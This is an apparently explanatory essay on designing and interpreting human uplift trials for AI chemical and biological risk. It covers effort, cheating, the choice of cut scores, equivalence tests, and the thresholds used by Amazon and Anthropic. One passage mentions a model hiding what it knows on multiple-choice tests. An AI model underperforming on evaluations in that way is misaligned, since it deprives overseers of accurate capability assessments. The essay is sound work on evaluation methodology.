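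Wise and DeMars (2010), in *Examinee Noneffort and the Validity of Program Assessment Results*, found that even a modest amount of rapid guessing could badly distort an evaluation of a college programme. They recommended filtering out the students who had not tried. Filtering is riskier in an uplift trial, because AI may affect who keeps trying. If weak participants give up without a chatbot but carry on with one, a filter will remove them only from the control arm. The remaining controls will be abler than the AI arm, and the uplift will look too small. Researchers can avoid this by first giving everyone a dull practice task and assigning only those who complete it to an arm.

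Timing also cannot separate effort from ability, since pupils may guess quickly because a question is too hard for them. Changing people's motivation at random isolates effort better. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) did this in two American and four Shanghai high schools. Tenth graders had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from PISA, the international test used to rank countries' school systems. About half the students got an envelope containing $25, or the equivalent in Chinese currency, and lost a dollar for every question they did not answer correctly. They learned about the money just before the test, so it could not have made them study harder.

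Without the money, the American students averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai students 20.5, according to Gneezy's registry entry for the experiment (2018). In a 2017 working paper, Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the money raised American scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions, or at least 0.20 standard deviations. Shanghai scores barely changed, and a second round of testing there did not change that conclusion. With the money, the American students attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions in the second half of the test. They also got a larger share of their attempted questions right, so they were not just guessing more. The researchers calculated that the same extra effort on the real 2012 PISA would have moved the United States from 36th to about 19th in mathematics.

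That calculation assumes that students in a few schools represent a country. In the experiment itself, effort clearly affected the scores, but the money closed only about a seventh of the gap between the American and Shanghai students.

### What low effort does to uplift

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40% among people who try, and people who do not try always fail. If a quarter of each arm does not try, the trial will record success rates of 15% and 30%, an uplift of 15 percentage points instead of 20.

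The two arms may not try equally hard, though. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* describes a common explanation of low effort, which is that people's motivation depends partly on how likely they think they are to succeed. A chatbot may make success seem more likely. If 10% of the AI arm and 30% of the control arm give up, the success rates will be 36% and 14%, an uplift of 22 points. Some of this uplift comes from the chatbot keeping people going, as may have happened with novices in RAND's cyber trial. That helps a half-hearted attacker, but not a determined one who would have kept going anyway.

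Effort may also help people more when they have AI. In the American schools, the money had little effect on students whose predicted scores were far below average, presumably because they did not know the mathematics. Extra effort could likewise do little for a novice with only the internet, while a novice with a chatbot can use extra hours to make progress. If so, a trial with unmotivated participants will understate the uplift for motivated ones. Researchers could test this by offering a bonus to a random half of each arm and checking whether it raises success more in the AI arm.

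### Paying people to act like an attacker

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, interviewed people who had run uplift studies and concluded that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Because many threat models involve someone highly motivated and persistent, they suggest paying participants an hourly rate suited to their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones.

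A bonus also gives the control arm a reason to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues point out. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants having little reason to use AI secretly, since most of those who answered their written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonuses. But this also gave those staff little incentive to spend another evening on a hard problem. Bonuses are probably worth the risk in a supervised laboratory, where cheating is harder, but less so in a study that people do at home.

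No legal payment will reproduce the motives of someone who wants to kill people. Money can buy more attempts, however, and the number of attempts has a large effect on uplift. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In this example, AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 20%.

| Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
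|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 points |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 11 points |

A trial that allowed one attempt would greatly understate the uplift for someone prepared to make five. For someone prepared to make 20, AI would raise the chance of eventual success by less, but it would still cut the average number of attempts needed from ten to five. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures or repeat the same mistake. Researchers should therefore record every attempt, so that readers can estimate what would happen if people kept trying.

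### Secret use of AI by the control arm

People in the control arm of an uplift trial can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in the control arm of a drug trial usually cannot get the drug elsewhere. For this reason, one researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in uplift trials, especially when the control arm has internet access. The control arm's use of AI, called contamination, usually makes uplift look smaller.

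Suppose again that the true success rate is 20% without AI and 40% with it. If a tenth of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI arm does, the control arm's success rate will be:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%

The measured gap falls from 20 points to 18. In general, if a share c of the control arm uses AI:

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

A researcher who knows c can divide the measured uplift by 1 − c to recover the true uplift, here 18/0.9 = 20. But the trial still needs about 23% more people to have the same chance of detecting the effect. In the 153-person laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI. By this formula, that would have reduced the measured uplift by only about 5%, far too little to explain the null result.

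The formula assumes that participants who cheat gain as much from AI as everyone else. They may gain more, perhaps because they are unusually good with AI or use it only on the step where they are stuck. If 10% of controls cheat and their success rate rises from 20% to 80%, the control arm's success rate will be 26%, and the measured gap will be 14 points instead of 20. Dividing by 0.9 raises the estimate only to just under 16.

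Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested blocking AI sites on the network or handing out laptops that open only approved programs. They also suggested monitoring the control arm and removing people who break the rules. Zhang's team logged every request to the models on its own platform, but could not rule out use of AI elsewhere. Blocking has the same weakness in a trial that lasts for weeks because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, participants can ask a chatbot at home and bring the answer back the next day.

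Another suggestion was an amnesty that lets participants admit after the study that they used AI, without losing pay, so that the researchers can exclude their data. People are more likely to confess if they already have their money and if the researchers promised the amnesty in writing at the start. But announcing it early may make cheating seem safe, so it is probably best to mention it after the last task.

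Excluding people who confess to cheating may not correct the estimate. For example, a control arm might have 100 people, of whom 20 would succeed without AI and ten cheat. If all ten cheats would otherwise have failed, excluding them leaves 20 successes among 90 people, or 22%, and the uplift estimate is still about 2 points too low. If all ten would have succeeded without cheating, excluding them leaves ten successes among 90, or 11%, and the estimate is about 9 points too high. It is safer to report the result with everyone in their assigned arm first, and then show how much it changes without the cheats.

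Some people will not admit to using AI even with an amnesty. Survey researchers handle embarrassing questions with a method called randomized response, in which each person privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" does not show that any particular person used AI. If 55% of the group says "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 5 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 10% used AI. But the coin adds a lot of chance variation. With 76 people, the estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so the method would suit only a much larger trial.

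### Leaked questions and shared answers

Leaked answers can bias uplift in either direction. Suppose participants would score 20% without AI and 40% with it if no answers had leaked, an uplift of 20 points, but the answers to 10% of the questions are online. If both arms find the leaked answers, they score 28% and 46%, and the uplift falls to 18 points. If only the AI arm benefits, because the model has the answers in its training data, the scores are 20% and 46%, and the uplift rises to 26 points.

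A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public sets online, although the researchers had given each set a code name to make searching harder. A code name cannot protect a question whose full text is on a website, since anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine. Private tasks are safer, but participants can leak those too. For example, if a trial enrols people in batches, the first batch can tell the next what to expect. Researchers can limit the effect of leaks by using several versions of a task and assigning them at random within each arm.

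McCaslin and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes recruit their own employees as participants, who may know each other and share answers. Participants who share a laboratory can also accidentally spoil each other's work. If one person contaminates a safety cabinet, the next person's samples may fail. Accidents like this reduce success in both arms, and researchers can mistake the resulting failures for a lack of skill.

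### What participants expect

Zhang's team notes that a chatbot has no equivalent of the dummy pill, which keeps everyone in a drug trial from knowing who has the real drug. People who know they have AI may work harder because they expect to succeed, and people without it may feel they got the worse assignment. Researchers call these expectancy effects. Hiding participants' assignments from the graders keeps the scoring fair, but it does not change how participants behave.

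Paskov and colleagues present a choice between treating participants' expectations about AI as a bias and treating them as part of normal AI use. The right choice may differ between the arms. A real attacker with a chatbot also knows they have it, so any confidence it gives them belongs in the estimate. But a real attacker without one has not just been randomly denied it, so disappointment in the control arm is a product of the experiment and exaggerates uplift.

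Researchers can reduce the disappointment by giving the control arm something useful, such as training in searching scientific papers, and by describing the trial as a comparison of research tools. They can also ask all participants how well they expect to do, before and after they learn their arm. A comparison between two models is easier to blind because researchers can present both through the same unlabelled interface. Participants may still guess from the answers which model is better, but they will not start with different expectations.

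### When schools want high scores

People other than the participants can also have incentives that distort a result. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. In schools, one result is score inflation, in which test scores rise by more than pupils' knowledge does.

In the 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding or penalising schools according to their results on a new state test. In *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) used the federal NAEP survey as an audit test, a second test of similar material that nobody has a reason to prepare for. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth graders' mathematics scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on the state test but by less than 0.2 on NAEP.

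Some of the difference could be legitimate, since the state test was closer to what Kentucky wanted its schools to teach. Low effort on NAEP is a less convincing explanation, because pupils' effort would have had to fall over those four years, not just be low, to hide a real improvement. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found that the choice of test could even change the direction of a trend. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking on the Texas state test but growing slightly on NAEP.

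Schools can inflate test scores without altering answer sheets. A teacher who notices that the test always includes a certain kind of graph can spend more time on graphs of that kind and less on the rest of the subject. Each decision looks reasonable, and the pupils do learn something, but their scores become a worse measure of how well they know the subject as a whole.

### When a developer wants a low score

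Campbell's law applies to uplift studies too, but a developer usually has a reason to prefer a low result, because it can then release its model sooner and with fewer restrictions. A school has to raise its pupils' scores to get the result it wants, but a developer can get a low result just by running a study that is bad at detecting uplift.

The table shows how ordinary design choices affect the chance of a statistically significant result in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. The success rates are invented. In the first row, the trial is large enough and the task is suitable.

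| Design | Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable trial | 20% | 40% | 100 | 88% |
| Much harder task | 3% | 8% | 100 | 34% |
| Too little time | 10% | 20% | 100 | 51% |
| Users with no AI training | 20% | 30% | 100 | 37% |
| Small sample | 20% | 40% | 25 | 33% |
| Milder versions combined | 10% | 15% | 50 | 11% |

The last row is the most worrying because nothing about that trial would look outrageous. It has 100 participants in total, close to the median of the studies in Paskov's interviews. The task is hard but possible, and the users are no worse at using AI than many members of the public. Yet the trial would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten, and the developer could then truthfully report no significant uplift.

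These choices do not prove bad faith. Small samples are cheaper, short trials fit between training a model and releasing it, and hard tasks are more realistic. The 153-person laboratory trial had a severe floor effect although a nonprofit ran it. Honest researchers can also produce biased results. If a team must choose between two defensible time limits, and its employer would prefer the result the shorter one is likely to give, the team may find the arguments for the shorter one more persuasive.

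Developers do not always get the result that suits them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning and acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. A developer may also want a reputation for caution, or fear the consequences of missing a real danger. Safety organisations also have interests, since alarming results attract attention and funding. Like schools, they may be tempted to inflate results, for example by choosing tasks that suit the model or by analysing the data until something is significant.

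Developers can also be selective about which results they report after a study ends. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that gave results only for models with their safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once people learned to get around the safeguards. They warn of what can happen when companies control the evidence about their own products, citing Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These are extreme cases from other industries, and they don't show how often this happens in AI.

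### Tests for failing on purpose

Clinical psychology offers more guidance on people who want low scores than school testing, which offers little. A person claiming compensation for a head injury may gain by appearing to have a bad memory, so psychologists use performance validity tests to check whether a low score is genuine.

In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person looks at 50 simple drawings and then picks each one out from a pair. The test looks difficult, but most people with real memory problems do well, so examiners are suspicious of a score below 45. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing, and would score 17 or lower less than 2% of the time. A score that low therefore suggests that the person recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

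Uplift studies can borrow the idea of an easy task that seems hard. If almost anyone who tries can do it, people who fail were probably not trying or did not understand the instructions. Researchers can give the task to both arms and report how many people passed. If a third of the participants fail it, the trial is poor evidence that AI does not help with the hard task. The clinical tests sometimes misjudge people with severe dementia, and an easy laboratory task could likewise wrongly flag people who are trying but clumsy. Researchers should therefore test it on motivated novices first.

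Checking for scores worse than guessing is less useful. It works on multiple-choice questions, including those given to a model that may be hiding what it knows. But a laboratory procedure has no guessing rate, and when most people fail despite trying, someone who fails on purpose looks the same as they do.

Performance validity tests check whether a person is trying. A poorly designed trial can show no uplift even if every participant works hard, so the trial itself also needs to be tested.

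### Positive controls

Laboratory scientists often include a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the experiment is working. An uplift trial can do the same with a third arm that gets help known to be useful, such as clear written instructions or a few hours with an expert.

Suppose 20% of people succeed with the internet, 22% with AI and 45% with an expert's help. The trial could evidently detect useful help, so the small gain from AI is informative. If the figures are 3%, 4% and 5%, even an expert made hardly any difference, so the trial provides very little evidence about AI. Only the first result should reassure a safety team, although the uplift from AI is tiny in both.

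The help must not be too strong. If an expert practically does the task for participants, the third arm will succeed even in a badly designed trial, so its success will not show whether the trial could have detected moderate uplift. A third arm also costs money, and a developer on a tight budget may have to take the extra participants from the other two arms. A cheaper version would give the positive control to a small group during the pilot, when the researchers can still change the task or the time limit.

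### Preregistration and outside control

Preregistration means writing down a study's design and analysis before collecting the data, and storing the plan where the researchers cannot quietly change it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would have led them to judge a model more dangerous, and whether they committed to that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Such a commitment makes it harder for developers to decide after a worrying result that the test was never very important.

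A study can be registered after its data are collected, so readers of an uplift study should check which came first. Gneezy registered the PISA experiment in December 2018, almost eight months after the last data came in. This is no reason to suspect the finding, because the main American result was already in the 2017 working paper.

Preregistration also doesn't fix a weak design. A developer could preregister the trial in the last row of the table, follow the plan exactly and still have only an 11% chance of detecting the effect. The plan should therefore state the smallest uplift that would matter and the trial's chance of detecting it, and the report should give the range of effects compatible with the data. In that trial, success rates of 10% and 15% would give a 95% interval from about −8 to +18 percentage points, and a developer could not present a possible uplift of 18 points as reassuring.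 Small samples produce wide intervals, so they are much less useful to a developer who has to rule out a dangerous uplift.

Outside researchers can make the choices that a developer might make in its own favor, such as the task, the time limit and the scoring. They may still depend on the developer for access to the model, and sometimes for money. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can protect the right to publish, though the researchers' bargaining power affects whether they can get one. A developer that has to run its own study can at least divide the work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the team members who collected the data did not have the answers to most of the questions and did not see the results until they had finished.

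An outside body could also hold back some tasks until a trial begins, which would give uplift studies something like an audit test. If a developer found 2 points of uplift on its own task and 20 on the held-back one, that would be a good reason to ask how it chose its task. The gap would not prove that it chose badly, because AI helps more with some tasks than with others. Outsiders would need the expertise to write and test held-back tasks safely, and each task loses its value once developers have seen it.

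### What a report should reveal

These checks do not help readers who cannot find out what happened in a trial. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is meant to fix this. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It sets out 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. For example, a report should give the exact version of the model, the safeguards in use and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. If it compares the model with people, it should also describe how the researchers motivated those people.

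STREAM covers benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks for the model alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the exclusion of trials with human participants as one of STREAM's gaps. STREAM does include preliminary advice on uplift studies in an appendix, which says researchers should report how they chose the task, how they recruited participants and trained them to use AI, what their sample was large enough to detect, and what they did about cheating. Reporting these details would expose most of the weaknesses in the table above. But developers get no score for following the appendix, so it is easier to ignore than STREAM's 28 criteria.

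STREAM also grades the report, not the study. A developer could run a trial that was almost certain to find nothing and earn top marks by describing it in full. A full description is still better than a vague one, since outsiders could see the problem and object.

Developers and governments may object that some details have to stay secret. A description of where novices got stuck, and which answers got them past that point, could help an attacker. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them for future trials. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and propose that developers withhold the sensitive details from the report but share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, whose statement the report would include. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar system of tiered access, in which different readers get different amounts of detail.

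The objection is a good reason to withhold the content of a task, but developers sometimes leave out much more than it justifies. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of participants, their pay, the hours they had, their training with AI, or the width of a confidence interval. Overall success rates are usually harmless too, although a breakdown by named step may not be. Readers need these facts to tell whether a finding of no uplift means anything.

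A third party's statement is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. Reviewers could write "We reviewed the study and have no concerns" after a month with the raw data or an hour with a slide deck. They should state what they saw, how long they had, who paid them, and whether they thought the trial could have detected a dangerous uplift.

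## Deciding how much uplift is too much

After a trial has been run, reported and reviewed, somebody has to decide whether the uplift it found is too much. Examiners make a similar decision when they turn a mark into a pass or a fail, a process they call standard setting.

### How examiners choose a pass mark

NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) presents the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. A performance standard describes the lowest acceptable level of performance, such as "can calculate a drug dose safely". The passing score, or cut score, is a point on the test's scale, such as 17 out of 20.

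The Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, is one way to turn the description into a number. Zieky and Perie explain the steps in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. A panel of judges, ideally 10 to 15, first agrees on what defines a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. Where estimates differ widely, one judge with a high estimate and one with a low estimate explain their reasons, and everyone may revise. Finally, the organisers add up each judge's estimates and average the totals.

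Here is an invented example with three judges and four questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Judge's cut score | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The average is 2.47, but scores out of 4 are whole numbers, so the officials responsible for the exam have to choose a pass mark of 2 or 3. Compared with 2, a pass mark of 3 fails more people who deserve to pass but passes fewer who deserve to fail.

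Zieky and Perie argue that there is no "true" cut score for even a perfect panel to discover. Equally competent judges have different opinions, so another panel would probably choose a different number. Zieky and Perie still recommend showing judges how real candidates performed, which can keep them from setting an unrealistic standard, such as requiring physical education students to run a mile in three minutes.

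Examiners check a cut score's consistency partly by looking at the spread among the judges' scores, which Ricker treats as a measure of the result's uncertainty. In the example, Judge C's cut score is a whole question higher than Judge B's, a large disagreement on a four-question test. Examiners can also estimate what share of candidates would get the same result on another version of the exam, which would be about half if a coin toss decided who passed.

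AI developers' safety frameworks often contain a performance standard with no cut score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon's framework for referring to "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material. A panel of judges could use Angoff's method to set the cut score. They would imagine a model that only just warrants stricter safeguards, and estimate how many of 100 novices would complete each task with its help.

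The panel would need data even more than examiners do, since experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the 153-person laboratory trial. The panel should therefore see the control arm's results from an earlier trial before making its estimates. Zieky and Perie also warn against judges with a personal reason to be strict or lenient, which is a good reason not to fill the panel with the developer's employees.

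### Amazon's definition of material uplift

Amazon's own uplift study, by Gupta and colleagues, did attach a number to "material". The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 non-experts took part. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attack in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological (using radioactive material) or nuclear. Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. (The published group sizes add up to 531, a small discrepancy that could hardly affect the results.)

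The control group planned for six hours with an internet search engine but no AI. The treatment group had the model from the start. The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then spent four hours revising their plans with it on the second. This design gave two estimates of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain from having the model while writing a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the treatment group with everyone who had planned without the model. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans from the first day to the second.

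At least two technical experts and two specialists in attackers' operations rated each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Staff had removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". If two ratings were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale, or 30 points apart on a percentage scale, another expert also rated the plan. The researchers then averaged the ratings.

The instructions to raters addressed two problems from OpenAI's 2024 study. Raters judged each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so an early mistake did not remove credit for later stages. They were also told not to penalise brief bullet points that included the necessary steps, which reduced the advantage of a model's wordiness.

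The researchers decided in advance that a model gives material uplift if, on at least one measure, the gain is both statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold for generative and revisionist uplift.

Gupta and colleagues reported material uplift only in the radiological domain. Amazon then added training examples aimed at that weakness and updated its content filters. In a retest under the same rule, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

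### Checking the rule against the results

The radiological finding is hard to reconcile with the rule, which requires both kinds of uplift, because the written results for that domain describe only generative uplift. Technical experts estimated that plans written from scratch with the model had an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for plans that people had revised with it. These figures do not rule out revisionist uplift, because they leave out how good the revised plans were on the first day. But unless the model also produced a large enough revisionist gain on the same measure, the result did not meet the rule, and Amazon was more cautious than the rule required.

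That caution seems right, because requiring both kinds of uplift is hard to justify. An attacker who starts with the model needs only generative uplift. The researchers found that the two kinds moved in significantly opposite directions in at least one domain, and concluded that they are different phenomena. Requiring both also makes a real danger easier to miss. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

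The study also corrected for multiple comparisons, as OpenAI had. With ten comparisons, this correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.005, which can reduce the chance of detecting an effect on a given measure from 80% to about 50%.

The 10% requirement means different things on different scales. On a rating from 0 to 10 it is one point, which seems reasonable. On a probability scale it is 10 percentage points, which is a lot for a rare outcome. Technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so the gain on that measure could not have reached 10 points even if the model had tripled the chance. The rule could still have flagged these plans on another measure, such as accuracy.

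The retest is encouraging, but the paper gives no group sizes or scores for it. The paper's summary describes the original radiological result as only slightly above the threshold. A result that close can fall below the threshold on a retest by chance alone, just as pupils who barely pass an exam often fail if they take it again. If the true uplift were exactly at the threshold, an unchanged model would fall below it in about half of retests. Including the original model in the retest would show how much of the drop in measured uplift came from the mitigation.

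### Rules that require every criterion

Amazon's model had to meet several criteria, including material uplift, before the study would count as finding uplift overall. Two of the other criteria concerned the quality of the model's instructions. Experts had to rate at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, and at least 70% of the plans had to involve conversations with technical instructions, which the researchers identified by keywords such as "procedure" and "gram". All four domains easily exceeded both thresholds, so the researchers could not use these criteria to distinguish more worrying domains from less worrying ones.

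The last criterion compared the experts' estimates of success with the record of past plots. In the records the researchers used, 55% of chemical plots had led to the use of an agent, but only 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%) had. These percentages became the thresholds for weapon delivery. The experts' estimates for the chemical plans averaged 11%, which was far below the chemical threshold but would have cleared the radiological one. A lower threshold makes some sense where past attackers nearly always failed, since even a modest chance of success would be an improvement. But an expert's guess about a written plan is a different quantity from the success rate of real plots, and experts who are generally optimistic will raise the estimates in every domain towards the thresholds.

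Examiners call a rule conjunctive if a candidate must pass every part, and compensatory if a high mark in one part can offset a low mark in another. In Zieky and Perie's example, the cut scores are 26 for geometry and 30 for algebra. A student with 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra fails under a conjunctive rule but passes under a compensatory one, because the student's total of 56 equals the sum of the two cut scores. According to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting*, assessment specialists tend to prefer compensatory rules because scores on individual items contain so much error.

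A conjunctive rule has opposite effects in licensing and in danger testing. If a pilot must pass every paper, a dangerous pilot is less likely to get a licence. If a model must exceed every criterion before anyone calls it dangerous, a dangerous model is more likely to get through. Suppose there are four independent criteria, each of which catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time:

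| Criteria needed to raise the alarm | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Any two | 97% | 1.4% |
| Any three | 82% | 0.05% |
| All four | 41% | Under 0.001% |

Requiring all four criteria misses more than half of the dangerous models. Real criteria are not independent, particularly when the same experts rate the same plans, so requiring all four would probably catch between 41% and 80% of dangerous models. There is still a trade-off between missing dangerous models and raising false alarms, and in this example requiring any two criteria is a much better rule unless false alarms are extremely harmful.

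The argument for conjunctive rules is that an attack can fail at any one of its steps. An excellent production plan is useless to someone who cannot obtain the materials. This is a good reason to require success at every step when judging a single plan, as RAND partly did in 2024 by using a geometric mean, but not to require several imperfect tests of the same danger to agree.

### Anthropic's thresholds, from a ratio to a judgement

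Anthropic once used a numerical cut score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic said it wanted to compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

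People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, earlier Anthropic trials found no significant uplift among 30 experts in 2024 and no evidence of uplift in a laboratory study with eight people.

*Claude 4*, an online primer, gives the cut score as 2.8 and the average scores as 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. Opus 4 was therefore below the cut score, but Anthropic considered the result close enough to worry about and released the model with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of this as a "precautionary and provisional action".

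The numbers support that decision. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If they are margins of error, the interval is wider. Even with the narrower interval, a model whose true ratio was 2.5 would get a result above 2.8 in nearly three out of ten identical trials. Examiners would call that classification unreliable. The AI group's cut score also depended on the control group's score. If the control group scores 25%, the AI group must score 70% to reach a ratio of 2.8, and if the control group scores above 36%, no model can reach it.

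Anthropic has since revised its safety policy to emphasise overall risk assessment over yes-or-no thresholds, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model when releasing it.) Anthropic still ran two uplift trials for that card, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biology scenarios.

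The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds in words. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic is not certain that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but treats it as if it has, and judges that it has not reached CB-2. Anthropic may leave out uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers the trials unlikely to change the assessment.

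Most of the human evidence in the September card comes from expert ratings without a control arm. Experts worked with the model and scored its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights few people in the world could provide). The median among biologists was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. An Angoff panel would have asked the chemists who gave the highest and lowest scores to explain them. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report such notable disagreements.

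Anthropic also gave five teams 16 hours to work on a defensive research problem. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with subject specialists from the teams with general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Their opinion cannot replace a control arm, because people are poor judges of what they would have managed without a tool they have just used for two days.

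MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the CB-2 decision may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. Anthropic also handles doubt inconsistently. It assumes that the model has crossed the CB-1 threshold because it cannot be sure otherwise, but doubt has not led it to assume the same for CB-2. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, though it called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. As a compromise, it restricted access to the model's help with biology research that could also serve an attacker.

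A threshold in words also may not specify what result would cross it, as became clear with Mythos 5.2 in November. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. Anthropic could have said beforehand, for example, that a feasibility score of 6 from two independent graders would count as crossing the line. That number would be a judgement, like any cut score, but the company could not have chosen it to fit the results.

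### From "no significant uplift" to "safe to release"

Kane also proposed treating validation as an argument. Whoever uses a score to justify a decision should set out every premise between the two and look for the weakest. The inference "the trial found no significant uplift, so the model may be released" needs four:

- *Scoring:* the scores accurately record how well participants did.
- *Generalization:* the result would be much the same with other participants, raters and tasks of the same kind.
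- *Extrapolation:* what holds in the trial also holds for real attackers.
- *Decision:* uplift this small is acceptable.

If each premise were independently 90% likely to be true, all four would be true only 66% of the time.

The scoring premise is weakest for written plans, because raters have to guess whether a plan would work and hardly ever learn whether they were right. Two experts with the same mistaken belief will agree, so Amazon's procedure for settling disagreements would not catch the error. Blinded raters are equally harsh or lenient toward both arms of the trial, so that error cancels when the arms are compared. But errors don't cancel if raters overlook the kind of detail that the model supplies, and random errors can still hide a real difference. Physical tests of laboratory samples avoid most of these problems.

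Generalization fails if a result is not significant only because the trial was too small. A significance test assumes that AI makes no difference, and a small trial rarely produces strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. The 153-person laboratory trial found no significant effect, but its interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, included more than a doubling of the success rate.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, which is the smallest uplift that would matter. They then assume that the true uplift is at least that large, and give up the assumption only if the data contradict it. In practice, they calculate an upper limit that the true uplift would exceed only 5% of the time in repeated trials, and check whether it is below the margin. (A full equivalence test also checks for a large negative effect, which a safety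 team can ignore.)

In this invented example, 10% of people succeed without AI and 12% with it, and the margin is 5 percentage points:

| People per arm | p-value for any difference | Upper limit on uplift | Below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 9.3 points | No |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 3.0 points | Yes |

The first two trials both found "no significant uplift", but only the larger one supports the claim that uplift is small. The third found significant uplift, yet it supports that claim even more strongly. Statistical significance is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

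Even if AI made no difference and 10% of participants succeeded in both arms, a trial would need about 620 people per arm for a 90% chance of meeting this standard with a 5-point margin. Developers may fairly object that no laboratory trial has come close to that size. They could use a more informative outcome than pass or fail, or combine several trials. If they can do neither, the trial cannot settle the question, and the release decision has to rest on other evidence, such as tests of the safeguards.

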